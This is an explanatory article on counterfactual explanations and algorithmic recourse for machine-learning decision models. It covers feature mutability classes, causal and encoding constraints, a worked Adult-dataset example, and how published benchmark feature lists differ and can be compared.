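# Mutability, actionability and causal constraints in counterfactual explanations, and how to benchmark them

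## What a counterfactual explanation is and why some changes must be ruled out

A counterfactual explanation explains a model's decision about a person by presenting an altered version of their input that would have led to a different decision. The model is usually a machine-learning model that makes or supports decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) brought the idea into machine learning. Its example is a borrower who earns £30,000, is refused a loan, and learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it.

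*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), a review of 39 papers, gives a slightly more detailed example. Alice asks a bank for a home loan, and the bank's model turns her down based on four features (the facts about a person that a model takes as input), which are her income, credit score, education and age. The bank could tell her that her credit score was too low, but that wouldn't tell her what to do next. A counterfactual explanation would describe a slightly different Alice whom the model approves, perhaps one with $10,000 more income or a new master's degree. An extra $50,000 would also work, but the smaller change is more useful to her. She can rely on this explanation only if the bank is still using the same model when she applies again.

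Recourse, a closely related term, means a set of changes that a person could actually make to reverse an unfavourable decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) distinguish the two in *Algorithmic Recourse*, saying that people learn from a counterfactual explanation "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". Every recourse leads to a counterfactual, but many counterfactuals describe a state the applicant cannot reach.

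### The original problem and the ten-years-younger applicant

Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, led a team whose work on counterfactual explanations started from European data protection law.

 The three authors wanted people to receive a usable explanation without any company having to disclose how its model works inside. They therefore treated the model as a sealed box and searched for the nearest input that produces a different output. Verma and colleagues write the problem like this:

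minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the list of Alice's actual feature values, and x′ is a candidate altered list. The model is f, so f(x′) is its decision on the altered list. The desired decision is y′, in this case approval, and d measures the distance between the two lists. The goal is to find the list closest to x among all those the model would approve.

Wachter and colleagues solve a version that suits standard optimisation software:

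minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and λ sets its weight. The software finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. In a test on diabetes risk with a target score of 0.5, the counterfactuals scored 0.51. Starting the search from several random points can give different counterfactuals for the same person.

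The explanation depends heavily on the distance function d. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (the typical distance of a value in the data from the feature's median), then adding up the results. The division puts dollars and years on a common scale and gives less weight to changes in features that vary widely between people. Adding absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

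Now suppose, with invented figures, that the median absolute deviation is $8,000 for income and ten years for age, and that the model would approve Alice if she either earned $10,000 more or were ten years younger. The distance is 10,000 / 8,000 = 1.25 for the income change and 10 / 10 = 1 for the age change, so the software returns the younger Alice. This is the correct solution to the problem as posed, because the formula treats age and income alike.

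Real data produce similar results. *ElliCE* (2026) presents a method for finding counterfactuals that still hold when the model is replaced by another that is almost as accurate. For one refused applicant in German Credit, a widely used lending dataset, the closest such counterfactual required waiting ten years. Holding age, sex and foreign-worker status fixed, while letting features such as the loan amount and duration vary, produced a counterfactual that needed larger changes, but the applicant could make them.

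Wachter and colleagues knew that a counterfactual might rest on something the person cannot alter. They proposed offering several different ones, in the hope that at least one would help. That improves the odds without guaranteeing anything, since every item on the menu may contain an impossible change. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, put the restriction into the problem itself:

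minimise cost(a; x) over a, subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The unknown is now an action a, a list of changes to add to x, and +1 stands for approval. The action set A(x) contains all the changes open to a person with features x, within any limits on direction and range. If the action set contains no reduction in age, the search cannot return one. For the linear models that the paper studies, a failed search proves that this person has no recourse under the model.

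### Three classes of feature

The simplest way to restrict a search is to divide the features into mutable ones, which may change, and immutable ones, which may not. Most of the methods in the review by Verma and colleagues that consider which features can change do this. The division is too coarse for a feature like Alice's credit score, which can change but which she cannot set. It changes when she earns more, borrows less or pays on time.

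If the list marks Alice's credit score as mutable, the search may recommend raising it by 60 points without identifying anything she can do to raise it. Marking the score as immutable also causes problems, because the search must then keep the old score in every counterfactual, even one in which her income has risen and her debts have shrunk. This excludes the situation she would be in after following the advice, and it may lead the bank to ask for a larger rise in income than she needs.

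Karimi and colleagues therefore use three classes.

| Class | Can the value change? | Can the person change it directly? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable | No | No | Race |
| Mutable but non-actionable | Yes, as a result of other changes | No | Credit score |
| Actionable | Yes | Yes | Bank balance |

Features that can change but cannot be acted on directly need their own category because features influence one another. If income affects a credit score, for example, a change in income can change the score even though the person cannot act on the score directly. If every feature were independent of the rest, a feature that could not be acted on directly could not be changed at all.

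If a feature is mutable but non-actionable, only direct action on it is ruled out. For an immutable feature, Karimi and colleagues also rule out changes to its causes, because these would change the feature. In their example, treating race as immutable makes birthplace immutable as well.

Names for these classes vary between papers. Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, use the same three classes and examples but call the actionable class "mutable". Age is hard to classify under any naming. Verma and colleagues list it beside income as a mutable feature, and in the same review they dismiss advice to become ten years younger as of little use. Both statements are reasonable because age does change, but only upwards and at a fixed rate, which the label "mutable" alone cannot express.

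### When one change forces another

Sorting the features does not rule out every impossible counterfactual. Suppose the bank tells Alice that she would have received the loan with a master's degree, everything else being equal. Education is actionable and the change goes in a possible direction. But if the degree takes two years, Alice will be two years older when she finishes it, so she can never have the degree at her current age, as the counterfactual requires. If the model scores older applicants lower, she might finish the degree, reapply and be rejected again.

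A causal constraint is a rule about how one feature must respond when another changes. In the degree-and-age rule from Verma and colleagues, for example, if education goes up, age must go up by at least some minimum. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) gives the example of advice to increase both salary and savings, which treats them as separate tasks although savings depend on salary.

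The original definition excludes such effects by design. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a statement about what the model would have returned if certain variables had taken other values "and all other variables had remained constant". They acknowledge that this treats features as independent, but argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay audience, and that counterfactuals can be useful without them.

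The fullest way to write down causal knowledge is a structural causal model: a set of equations that states how each feature is produced from its causes and from unobserved factors. One equation might give Alice's credit score as a function of her income, her debts and a remainder that stands for everything the bank has not recorded, such as a missed payment on an old phone contract. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, write the general form as

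xᵢ := fᵢ(εᵢ; paᵢ)

where xᵢ is a feature, paᵢ are its direct causes (its "parents"), εᵢ is the unobserved remainder, and fᵢ is the rule that combines them. The sign := marks a direction. Income helps to produce the credit score, and overwriting the score in a database would not give Alice a raise. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses the fuller definition by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which adds a probability distribution over the unobserved factors. With such a model, one can work out what else would change if Alice earned more.

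Stating a single rule such as "a new degree requires added years" takes much less knowledge than writing a full set of equations. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a short follow-up to their review, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2021) observe that most datasets come without a structural causal model and that a complete one is almost infeasible to obtain. They add that partial models are enough to produce meaningful counterfactuals.

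### Advice to the applicant and audit of the model

So far the purpose of a counterfactual has been to help Alice get the loan. Wachter and colleagues say it should also help people understand a decision and give them grounds to contest it. A counterfactual can do both well even if the change it describes is impossible.

Their experiment shows this. They trained a small neural network on a dataset of law students to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. For five students, they then computed what changes would have produced an average predicted grade. With their preferred distance measure, the counterfactuals for the three white students changed only the LSAT score. For one of the two Black students, who had an LSAT score of 28, the counterfactual was a score of 33.5 and being white. For the other, it was a score of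 35.8 and being white.

Telling a student to change race is useless and insulting as advice, but for an audit of the network it is the most important line in the results, because it shows that the prediction for that student depends on race. A search that held race fixed would have missed this. Williams and colleagues repeat a warning from the legal and computing scholars Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan that emphasizing the features that are easiest to change may conceal a model's reliance on immutable ones.

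A counterfactual that changes race shows that the network depends on race, but Wachter and colleagues warn against reading an unchanged protected feature as evidence that the feature played no part. The counterfactuals for the three white students came from the same network and left race unchanged, so an auditor who saw only those three would have found no sign that the network depended on race.

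Researchers disagree about how much a counterfactual proves when it changes a protected feature. Verma and colleagues write that if changing a legally sensitive feature changes the prediction, the model is inherently biased. Wachter and colleagues note that dependence on a protected feature does not by itself establish illegal discrimination, and that large-scale statistical analysis is probably a better tool for finding systematic bias than explanations of single decisions. Their more cautious view fits the evidence better. A counterfactual that changes race gives an auditor a good reason to investigate, but the investigation needs more than one student's result.

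Counterfactuals used for advice and for audit also need to treat causal links between features differently. In an audit, a counterfactual can help people check their records for errors. If a clerk mistypes Alice's age, her degree doesn't change, so it makes sense to vary one feature and hold the rest fixed. But if Alice goes back to university for two years, she also gets older. Wachter and colleagues defend the assumption that features vary independently, which is reasonable for checking data but not for planning a change like Alice's.

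Whether to lock a feature therefore depends on what the counterfactual is for and how much reason there already is to trust that the model is fair. A bank that wants to explain decisions to applicants and also audit its model should run one search with race locked for the letter to the applicant and another with race free to vary for the audit.

### Validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility

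Researchers usually judge counterfactuals by a few numerical measures. These are proxies for what matters to the applicant, which is whether they could manage the suggested changes. A user study would test this more directly, but Verma and colleagues found none in the papers they reviewed in 2020.

Validity is the share of counterfactuals that receive the desired decision from the model. If a method produces 100 altered applicants and the model approves 93 of them, validity is 93%.

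Proximity is the distance between the original input and the counterfactual, and a smaller distance is better. The choice of distance measure can change the ranking of two counterfactuals, as in the comparison between Alice's income and her age.

Sparsity, often written L0, is the number of features that a counterfactual changes. Some papers instead count changes to encoded columns, the numerical columns that represent a feature in the model's input. For example, education might be encoded as one column per level of schooling, each holding a 0 or a 1. Changing Alice's degree from a bachelor's to a master's then changes one feature but two encoded columns, so sparsity figures are comparable only between papers that count the same thing.

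Plausibility is how closely a counterfactual resembles the data the model was trained on. In the law school experiment, a cruder distance that ignored the different scales of the features led to implausible counterfactuals, giving one student a grade average of 8.4 and another an average of −1.6. One common plausibility measure, which *ElliCE* uses, is the local outlier factor. It compares how dense the data are around the counterfactual with how dense they are around its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 means that the densities are about the same, and higher values mean that the counterfactual is more of an outlier.

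A counterfactual can be plausible even if a person could not follow its advice. Karimi and colleagues point out that the dataset may well contain someone who resembles the applicant and has a higher credit score. That makes the counterfactual plausible, although the applicant cannot act directly on the score. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) defines feasibility by immutable features and limits on the direction of change, and treats plausibility as an additional desirable property.

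Suppose the bank's records include many approved applicants who have Alice's income, credit score and degree but are ten years younger. A counterfactual that makes Alice ten years younger is then valid, close to the original, highly plausible, and as sparse as possible because it changes only her age. These four measures compare the counterfactual with the model's decision, Alice's present situation and other people's data, but not with what Alice can do. Detecting the fault requires a separate count of forbidden changes, and someone must first specify which changes are forbidden.

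## Writing down the permitted changes for one dataset

A program can reject a counterfactual that makes Alice younger only if it has a rule that age cannot decrease. Writing such rules for a dataset starts with a feature list, which records whether each feature is immutable, mutable or actionable. The next step is to limit the direction and range of changes, followed by adding rules that link features and then rules for the encoded columns that the model receives. Together, these rules define an action set for each person.

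Many researchers test their methods on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) lists counterfactuals for one woman in the dataset. She is 33, Black and never married, has some college education, and works 40 hours a week as an executive in the federal government. According to one counterfactual, the model would predict a higher income if she were 38, married, white and a husband, with her gender still female. Any reader would reject this counterfactual, but a program can reject it only if someone has written a rule that excludes it.

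### Purpose and time horizon

The purpose of a counterfactual affects which directions of change to permit, as well as which features to lock. *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows a pair of Adult records for a 29-year-old woman. The model predicts an income above $50,000 when she has a bachelor's degree and a white-collar job, but not when she has an associate degree and a blue-collar job. The pair helps explain the higher prediction, but it can't serve as advice because she can't undo her degree. A rule against lowering education therefore belongs in a specification for advice, but in one for explanation it would exclude useful counterfactuals like this one.

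Finding an action that changes the prediction can be a good sign in one application and a bad sign in another. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) describes audits that test whether a person can change a model's prediction at all. In lending, the action set contains what applicants can do, and it is a warning sign if an applicant has no route to approval. In content moderation, the action set contains the tricks available to someone trying to get around the model, so any route they find is a warning sign.

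The time horizon is the longest time that following the advice may take. For a 37-year-old man who finished high school, *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* reports a counterfactual in which he is 53 and has a vocational associate degree. This change is possible, but of little use to someone who wants a loan in the next few years. A five-year horizon would exclude this counterfactual by capping the increase in age at five years, and would also limit which degrees he could finish.

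### Classifying each feature

The next step is to go through the data dictionary, which defines each column, and ask whether each value can change within the horizon and whether the person can change it directly. Kothari and colleagues recommend starting with constraints that hold for everyone, such as physical limits and protected attributes. Constraints that differ between individuals can come later.

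Some authors use only two classes. Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues (2021) do this in *MCCE*, a method that samples realistic records and discards the unsuitable ones. They acknowledge the difference between race and a credit score but treat both as fixed, which keeps the method simple.

A feature may also need to stay fixed for policy reasons. People can marry, but *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* gives marriage as an example of something a model's owner should not treat as actionable. Recording the reason next to the feature's class is useful because, if the purpose changes from advice to audit, a policy reason may no longer apply, while a physical one still does.

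Sometimes redefining the feature is the better remedy. In the same paper, an audit of a credit-card model found customers without recourse because the model used a column for whether they had ever defaulted, and no action can undo a past default. The paper suggests using a column for recent defaults instead, which would change over time.

Classifying a feature as actionable means only that some real action would change it, and doesn't identify that action. *Learning Actionable Counterfactual Explanations in Large State Spaces* criticises advice such as raising coding experience from four years to five or more, because it is overly specific and doesn't correspond neatly to anything people do.

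### Direction, range and step size

A person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, so education level can only increase. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* calls such features conditionally immutable, because whether they can change depends on their current value. If aⱼ is the change to feature j, the rule is aⱼ ≥ 0.

Failing to specify which way a feature may change can produce perverse advice. The paper's example for a 28-year-old borrower includes going from no payments 60 to 89 days late to one. The model had learned a positive weight of 0.85 for these late payments, and the action set let the count move either way, so adding a late payment improved the borrower's score. A rule that the count may not rise would have removed the suggestion, but it would not have corrected the model's strange weight.

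The range sets the lowest and highest permitted values, and the step size sets the spacing between them, so the number of credit cards can be restricted to whole numbers. On the PyPI page for *actionable-recourse*, the paper's Python package, education can only increase, one level at a time, between levels 0 and 3.

If the limits are too tight, the program may wrongly report that a person has no recourse. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* recommends loose limits, since drastic advice will at least show up as very difficult. Software often infers limits from the data, which is convenient but risky. In the paper's specification for German Credit, the loan amount is capped at $14,318, yet one of the applicants it discusses asked for $15,857, so a strict check would reject that applicant's record before any change.

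Allowing a feature to change in only one direction can make results look worse. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) took people whose nearest counterfactual made them younger and searched again without letting age decrease. The new nearest counterfactuals were significantly further away, but these people lost nothing because they could never have used the closer ones.

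### Rules that link features

Some linking rules concern the altered record alone. In Adult, the relationship column has the categories "husband" and "wife", so a husband should also be male and married. Database researchers would write this as a denial constraint, a rule that certain values may not occur together. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) applies such constraints to counterfactuals. Other linking rules compare the altered record with the original, such as the rule that Alice must be older once she has her degree.

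*GeCo* (2021), a system for generating counterfactuals quickly, restricts the direction of some changes in the Adult dataset and links some changes to others. Age and education can only increase, and education can increase only if age does too. Marital status, relationship, gender and native country can't change. One of its rules for a credit dataset links an increase in one feature to a decrease in another. If the number of low-spending months in the last six goes up, the number of high-spending months must go down.

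For a program, a link becomes an inequality or a logical formula. Kothari and colleagues write the link between time at an address and age as

a_residence ≤ a_age

so that three more years at the same address require at least three more years of age. The inequality also deals with changes that happen at the same time. If someone spends the same three years in one home and one job, two such rules still require only three years of ageing. A program that added the years from each rule would make the person six years older.

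Wang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations*, use a simpler notation. Each feature has a marker m that is 1 if the feature changes and 0 if it doesn't. An immutable feature has m = 0, and "if education changes, age changes" becomes

m_education = 0 or m_age = 1

This suits their method, which moves each feature to a preset value. But the markers can't express "at least three years", because they don't record the size of a change.

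It is easy to write a link backwards. Suppose e′ is 1 if the altered person has a job and 0 otherwise, and h′ is their weekly working hours. The rule that a person without a job works no hours is

h′ ≤ 168e′

where 168 is the number of hours in a week. Kothari and colleagues print the inequality with the two features swapped, which would allow an unemployed person to work 40 hours. The quick-start code on PyPI's *reachml* page, which documents their software, contains a similar slip: it gives one feature an upper step limit of −1 and a lower one of +1.

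The software can check whether the data obey the rules, but this catches only rules that are too strict. A rule that is too loose, such as one that lets an unemployed person work 40 hours, still passes because the data may contain no such person. Adult also can't confirm the direction in which a feature may change, because it has only one record per person. A better test is to write a few impossible records by hand. If the software accepts any of them, a rule is missing or wrong.

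### Keeping the rules intact through encoding

Rules written for categories must also hold for the encoded columns. If marital status has one column each for married, single and other, every person has a 1 in exactly one of them, so the altered columns must satisfy

x′_married + x′_single + x′_other = 1

with each value equal to 0 or 1. Some datasets drop one column because the other two determine it. The sum may then be 0 or 1, but not 2.

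The rule has to apply to the resulting values. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* gives an example of a constraint that lets an action alter at most one column in a group, but this isn't enough to preserve an encoding. With all three marital columns present, moving from single to married alters two columns, so the constraint would block that legitimate change. It would also allow a change to one column that leaves a record with two marital statuses.

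Ordered features often use a thermometer encoding, in which each column records whether the value has reached a threshold. Kothari and colleagues encode monthly income with columns for at least $3,000, $5,000 and $10,000. Of the eight possible combinations, only 000, 100, 110 and 111 are valid, because anyone who reaches a higher threshold has also reached the lower ones. For less regular encodings, they list the valid combinations and record in a table which ones a person can reach from each starting point.

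All the columns that encode a feature also need the same class. The example on the *actionable-recourse* page locks four age columns. If it locked only the column for people under 25, the search could still switch on the column for people over 60. Adult has a related problem because it stores education twice, as a name and as a number. *GeCo* puts these two columns in one group.

The rules turn a person's record into a list of records they could reach. In the PyPI example for *reachml*, a 32-year-old last defaulted five years ago. The person can hold any of three types of job, and the time since default can rise by one year. This gives six reachable records, three with age 32 and three with age 33. The code marks age as non-actionable, but the link between age and time since default raises age when a year passes.

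### Three levels of detail

Published specifications fall roughly into three levels of detail, from a bare mask (one yes/no entry per feature) to a full action set.

| Level | Can express | Cannot express | What someone must specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no mask | Race stays the same | Age may rise but not fall | One answer per feature |
| Mask with directions and ranges | Education may rise as far as a bachelor's degree | The degree takes three years | A direction, two limits and a step size per feature |
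| Full action set | The degree adds at least three years to age | Uncertain effects, such as how far a raise improves a credit score | All of the above, plus every rule that joins features |

*A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) uses a mask for Adult that fixes race, sex and native country. Its example is a 24-year-old who works 30 hours a week and has no capital gains. The chosen counterfactual changes only his capital gains, raising them to $17,327. The mask allows this because it doesn't fix capital gains. A permitted range for capital gains could have ruled this out, or at least forced someone to decide how large a gain was realistic.

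Limits on the direction in which a feature can change, or on its range, take little extra work, and many methods accept them. *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2019) tests two rules on the Adult dataset, that neither age nor education can decrease. *ElliCE* accepts restricted ranges.

A full action set also needs rules for linked features, but there can be far fewer of these rules than pairs of features. HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, has 43 encoded columns in the version that Kothari and colleagues use, which makes 903 pairs, yet their specification needs only 20 joint rules. Nine of these preserve encodings, eight require someone with a given number of accounts carrying a balance to have at least that many accounts, and only three concern the passage of time. Most of the extra work is therefore bookkeeping that someone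 could do from the data dictionary.

To measure what the simpler levels miss, the same study searched for advice at each level and checked it against the full rules. With a linear model and the search tool from *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, rules about fixed features, whole numbers and valid values left 95.5% of rejected applicants with advice that broke a rule. Adding rules about the direction of change reduced this to 41.1%. With DiCE, a search tool that works with any model, the share fell less, from 50.3% to 34.8%. For a model built from decision trees, it fell only from 46.7% to 42.0%.

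With looser rules, applicants without recourse also went unnoticed. Under the full rules, 22.2% of the applicants rejected by the linear model had no recourse, but under the simplest rules, the first tool returned advice for 99.9% of all those rejected. A bank that used only a mask would have believed that almost every rejected applicant could qualify.

Stricter rules lower validity. *PACE* (2026) writes its rules for Adult in Answer Set Programming, a language in which the user states conditions and a solver finds the combinations that satisfy them. On 1,000 test records, methods without such rules reached the desired prediction more often than *PACE* but frequently broke the rules, while *PACE*'s counterfactuals satisfied them all.

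### A worked example from Adult

Suppose a lender uses the Adult model's income prediction to set credit limits and wants to give the 33-year-old executive advice she could follow within five years. Suppose also that she could finish a bachelor's degree in three years while working. The specification below covers eight features and holds the others fixed. Its 60-hour limit comes from *GeCo*, and its other limits are illustrative.

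| Feature | Class | Direction | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Mutable but non-actionable | Up | 33 to 38 | Rises only with the time that other changes take |
| Education | Actionable | Up | Some college to bachelor's | A master's would take longer than five years |
| Hours per week | Actionable | Either | 20 to 60, whole hours | Longer weeks are unrealistic |
| Occupation | Actionable | Unordered | Any listed occupation | She can change jobs |
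| Marital status | Immutable | None | Never married | A lender should not advise marriage |
| Relationship | Immutable | None | Not in family | "Husband" and "wife" depend on sex and marital status |
| Race | Immutable | None | Black | Protected attribute |
| Sex | Immutable | None | Female | Protected attribute |

Three joint rules complete the action set:

- If education rises to a bachelor's degree, age must rise by at least three years.
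- If no other change takes time, age stays the same. Without this rule, the search could simply advise her to wait five years.
- Each categorical feature keeps exactly one active column, and the two education features change together.

Proposal A gives her a bachelor's degree at 33, and proposal B gives her the same degree at 36. Neither changes anything else. To test a proposal, the program subtracts her current record from the proposed one and checks whether the difference belongs to her action set.

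| Specification | A: degree at 33 | B: degree at 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask with age fixed | Pass | Fail |
| Mask with age free | Pass | Pass |
| Mask with directions and ranges | Pass | Pass |
| Full action set | Fail | Pass |

The mask with age fixed wrongly accepts A, a degree she cannot have at 33, and wrongly rejects B, a degree she could have at 36. If age is free to change, the mask accepts B but also accepts a degree at 23. Adding directions and ranges excludes the degree at 23 but still allows A, because its age and education are each acceptable separately. Only the rule linking age and education rejects A and accepts B. Passing the action set doesn't make B valid, so the lender still has to run the model on it.

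Advice based on the table doesn't need a rule that husbands must be male, because sex, marital status and relationship all stay fixed. An audit that lets sex vary would need this rule, because changing a married man's sex to female would otherwise leave the relationship recorded as husband.

### Common errors and how they appear

A search that changes encoded columns independently can raise the score by producing an impossible record. The German Credit model in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* has one column for a checking balance of at least 0 and another for at least 200. Switching on the first lowers the applicant's score by 0.324, and switching on the second raises it by 0.254. If someone's balance rises from below 0 to above 200, both columns switch on and the score falls by 0.070. A search that treats the columns as independent can switch on only the second and gain 0.254,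 but no balance can be both at least 200 and below 0. Such errors leave a thermometer encoding with a higher threshold on and a lower one off, or a categorical feature with no active column or several. Repairing the record after the search isn't safe, because the repair can reverse the model's decision, as it could here.

A frozen age is harder to notice, since each value in the record looks normal. The same German Credit specification fixes age but lets applicants move from at most one year in their current job to at least four, which takes three years. The mistake is harmless in this model because the job change adds 0.618 to the score and three years of age would add another 0.050. In a model that gives older applicants lower scores, it could cause the same problem as Alice's degree. A simple check is to look for counterfactuals in which years of education, employment or residence increase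 while age stays the same. Kothari and colleagues' specification for the same dataset links both employment and residence to age.

The never-married woman who becomes a husband illustrates a third error, which is leaving a proxy for an immutable feature free to change. Her sex doesn't change, so checking that column doesn't reveal the error. But the model also uses the relationship column, where "husband" marks her as a married man. Counting the records that combine "husband" with "female" reveals the error. Fixing every feature that correlates with sex would leave few actionable features, because occupation and working hours correlate with it too. A reasonable test is whether the definition of a category includes the immutable feature, as the definition of "husband" does.

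Rules can also contradict each other. In the specification that Kothari and colleagues give for Give Me Some Credit, another lending dataset, one list allows the columns for real-estate loans only to increase and another allows them only to decrease, so these columns can't change at all, even though they are listed as actionable. Counting violations won't reveal the contradiction, because the results contain no forbidden changes. An actionable feature that never changes for anyone is a sign of this problem.

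## Comparing published feature lists and reaching agreement

Two careful teams can follow the same steps for the same dataset and still write different lists. The lender in the worked example fixed marital status because it should not advise people to marry, but researchers with no lender in mind might allow it to change. A method's count of forbidden changes therefore depends on the list used, and published lists for the most common datasets differ considerably.

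### What the published lists contain

Many lists come from benchmarks that compare a range of methods on the same data. *CARLA* (Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues, 2021) compares 11 methods and lists the features that must stay fixed in each of three datasets. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) covers 27 methods and four datasets. Other lists come from papers about a single method. For example, *Unifying Perspectives* (Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that can find one shared direction of change for a group of people, and applies it to HELOC.

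The table compares rules for five datasets. One of them, COMPAS, holds records of criminal defendants, and models trained on it predict who will reoffend.

| Dataset | Source | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Pawelczyk and colleagues | Age, sex and race fixed |
| Adult | Ahmed and colleagues | Age and sex fixed; socioeconomic features free |
| Adult | *GeCo* | Sex, marital status, relationship and native country fixed; age and education can only rise |
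| Adult | *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* | Race, sex and native country fixed |
| COMPAS | Pawelczyk and colleagues | Sex and race fixed |
| COMPAS | Ahmed and colleagues | Age group, sex and race fixed; criminal history free |
| German Credit | *ElliCE* | Age, sex and foreign-worker status fixed; loan amount and duration free |
| German Credit | *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* | Age fixed; time in current job can rise |
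| German Credit | Kothari and colleagues | Age linked to time in current job and at current address |
| Give Me Some Credit | Pawelczyk and colleagues | Age fixed |
| Give Me Some Credit | *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* | Number of late payments can rise or fall |
| Give Me Some Credit | Kothari and colleagues | Real-estate loans actionable, but locked by two contradictory rules |
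| HELOC | Furman and colleagues | Five of 23 features free, four of them in one direction only |
| HELOC | Kothari and colleagues | Accounts with a balance cannot outnumber accounts; three rules about the passage of time |

COMPAS and HELOC have fewer entries because few papers print feature lists for them. The CARLA library's documentation names HELOC as one of four built-in datasets, but the 2021 CARLA paper gives fixed features only for the other three. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that stores the mutability, actionability and bounds of features in 18 datasets, including Adult, German Credit, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC, but the paper prints none of these settings. DiCE leaves any ranges and fixed features for its users to set.

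Recourse Bench also has a dataset called Credit and cites the Give Me Some Credit competition as its source. It treats the columns for sex and age group as immutable. Give Me Some Credit has no column for sex, so the table omits this description, which probably belongs to a different lending dataset.

Even the number of features in a dataset varies between papers. *Disagreement Amongst Counterfactual Explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2023) reports 14 features in Adult and 20 in German Credit, while the versions in *CEL* have 12 and 18. A list written for the 12-feature version of Adult therefore doesn't cover the other two features.

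Researchers treat age in at least four ways. Ahmed and colleagues fix it in the Adult dataset. Verma and colleagues call it mutable, and *GeCo* and *Unifying Perspectives* let it rise but not fall. For German Credit, Kothari and colleagues tie it to the time other changes take. Treatment can vary even within one paper. Pawelczyk and colleagues fix age in Adult and Give Me Some Credit but do not include it among the fixed features of COMPAS.

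Sex is the only feature fixed in all four Adult lists. Age, race, marital status, relationship and native country are each fixed in at least one list but not in all four, although two lists do not mention race.

### Why the lists differ

Some lists differ because they cover different time horizons. A person's age barely changes before an application next month, but it rises by five in five years. For HELOC, Furman and colleagues chose five features that people could change quickly, such as the share of available credit they use. HELOC also includes the number of months since a person opened their oldest account. That number rises by 12 a year without any action, so a list with a five-year horizon should treat it as mutable but non-actionable.

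Lists can also differ over whose actions count. The fourth dataset in Recourse Bench, Boston Housing, describes areas in and around Boston and their home values. Ahmed and colleagues make every feature actionable and call the dataset a "highly permissive testing environment". Its features include the local crime rate and whether the area borders the Charles River. A city government might reduce crime over several years, but a homeowner can't do so alone, and neither can change whether the area borders the river. "Actionable" has no clear meaning here until someone specifies who would act.

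Criminal history in COMPAS raises the same question. Ahmed and colleagues leave it free, whereas the general rule in *Unifying Perspectives* fixes "historical records" along with race and gender. A defendant can't undo a past conviction, although a court may be able to clear it from the record. In Recourse Bench, criminal history is also the only thing left to change once age group, sex and race are fixed. Recourse Bench says that methods that alter one COMPAS column suggest "a single, highly actionable change". If those methods kept to the list, they changed the defendant's criminal history. Fixing criminal history too would leave nothing free. COMPAS is therefore a poor dataset for testing advice, though it can still be used to audit a model.

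Another group of differences comes from the lists' purposes, because an audit needs to let sensitive features change. All four Adult lists fix sex, which is sensible for giving advice but means they cannot be used to test whether a model depends on sex.

Other differences are ethical. Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *RealAC*, distinguish features that are immutable by nature, such as ethnicity, from those that are immutable by choice, and describe marital status as "contextually sensitive". *GeCo* fixes marital status, while Pawelczyk and colleagues leave it free. Ethical views can also affect the direction in which a feature may change. In the HELOC list of *Unifying Perspectives*, the number of revolving accounts with a balance, such as credit cards, may only fall. People can run up a balance on another card, so the limit reflects what a lender ought to recommend, not what is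 possible.

Finally, some choices are made for convenience. Pawelczyk and colleagues reduced each categorical feature in Adult to two values, such as "US" and "non-US" for native country, because several of their methods couldn't handle more. If marital status is recorded only as married or not married, nobody can write the rule that a married person may become divorced but can never again be "never married".

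Arefeen and colleagues chose the fixed features at random for each dataset instead of writing lists. This is a fair way to test whether a method keeps the chosen features fixed. But a random choice may fix someone's working hours and allow their race to change, so the resulting counterfactuals are little help in judging whether people could use the advice.

Much of this disagreement would disappear if authors stated their assumptions. Feature lists can differ without conflicting if they are meant for different time horizons, such as one month and five years, or for different actors or purposes. Better software and documentation can remove most differences that arise from convenience. Ethical disagreements are harder to resolve, because two people can agree on the purpose, actor and time horizon and still disagree about whether a lender may suggest that an applicant marry.

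### Measuring agreement between two lists

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of features that two lists put in the same class. It tends to look high because most lists fix only a few features, so any two of them will agree on many of the free ones. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the chance agreement, which is the agreement expected if each author fixed as many features as in their own list but picked them at random. Kappa is 1 if the lists agree completely, 0 if they agree only as much as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less.

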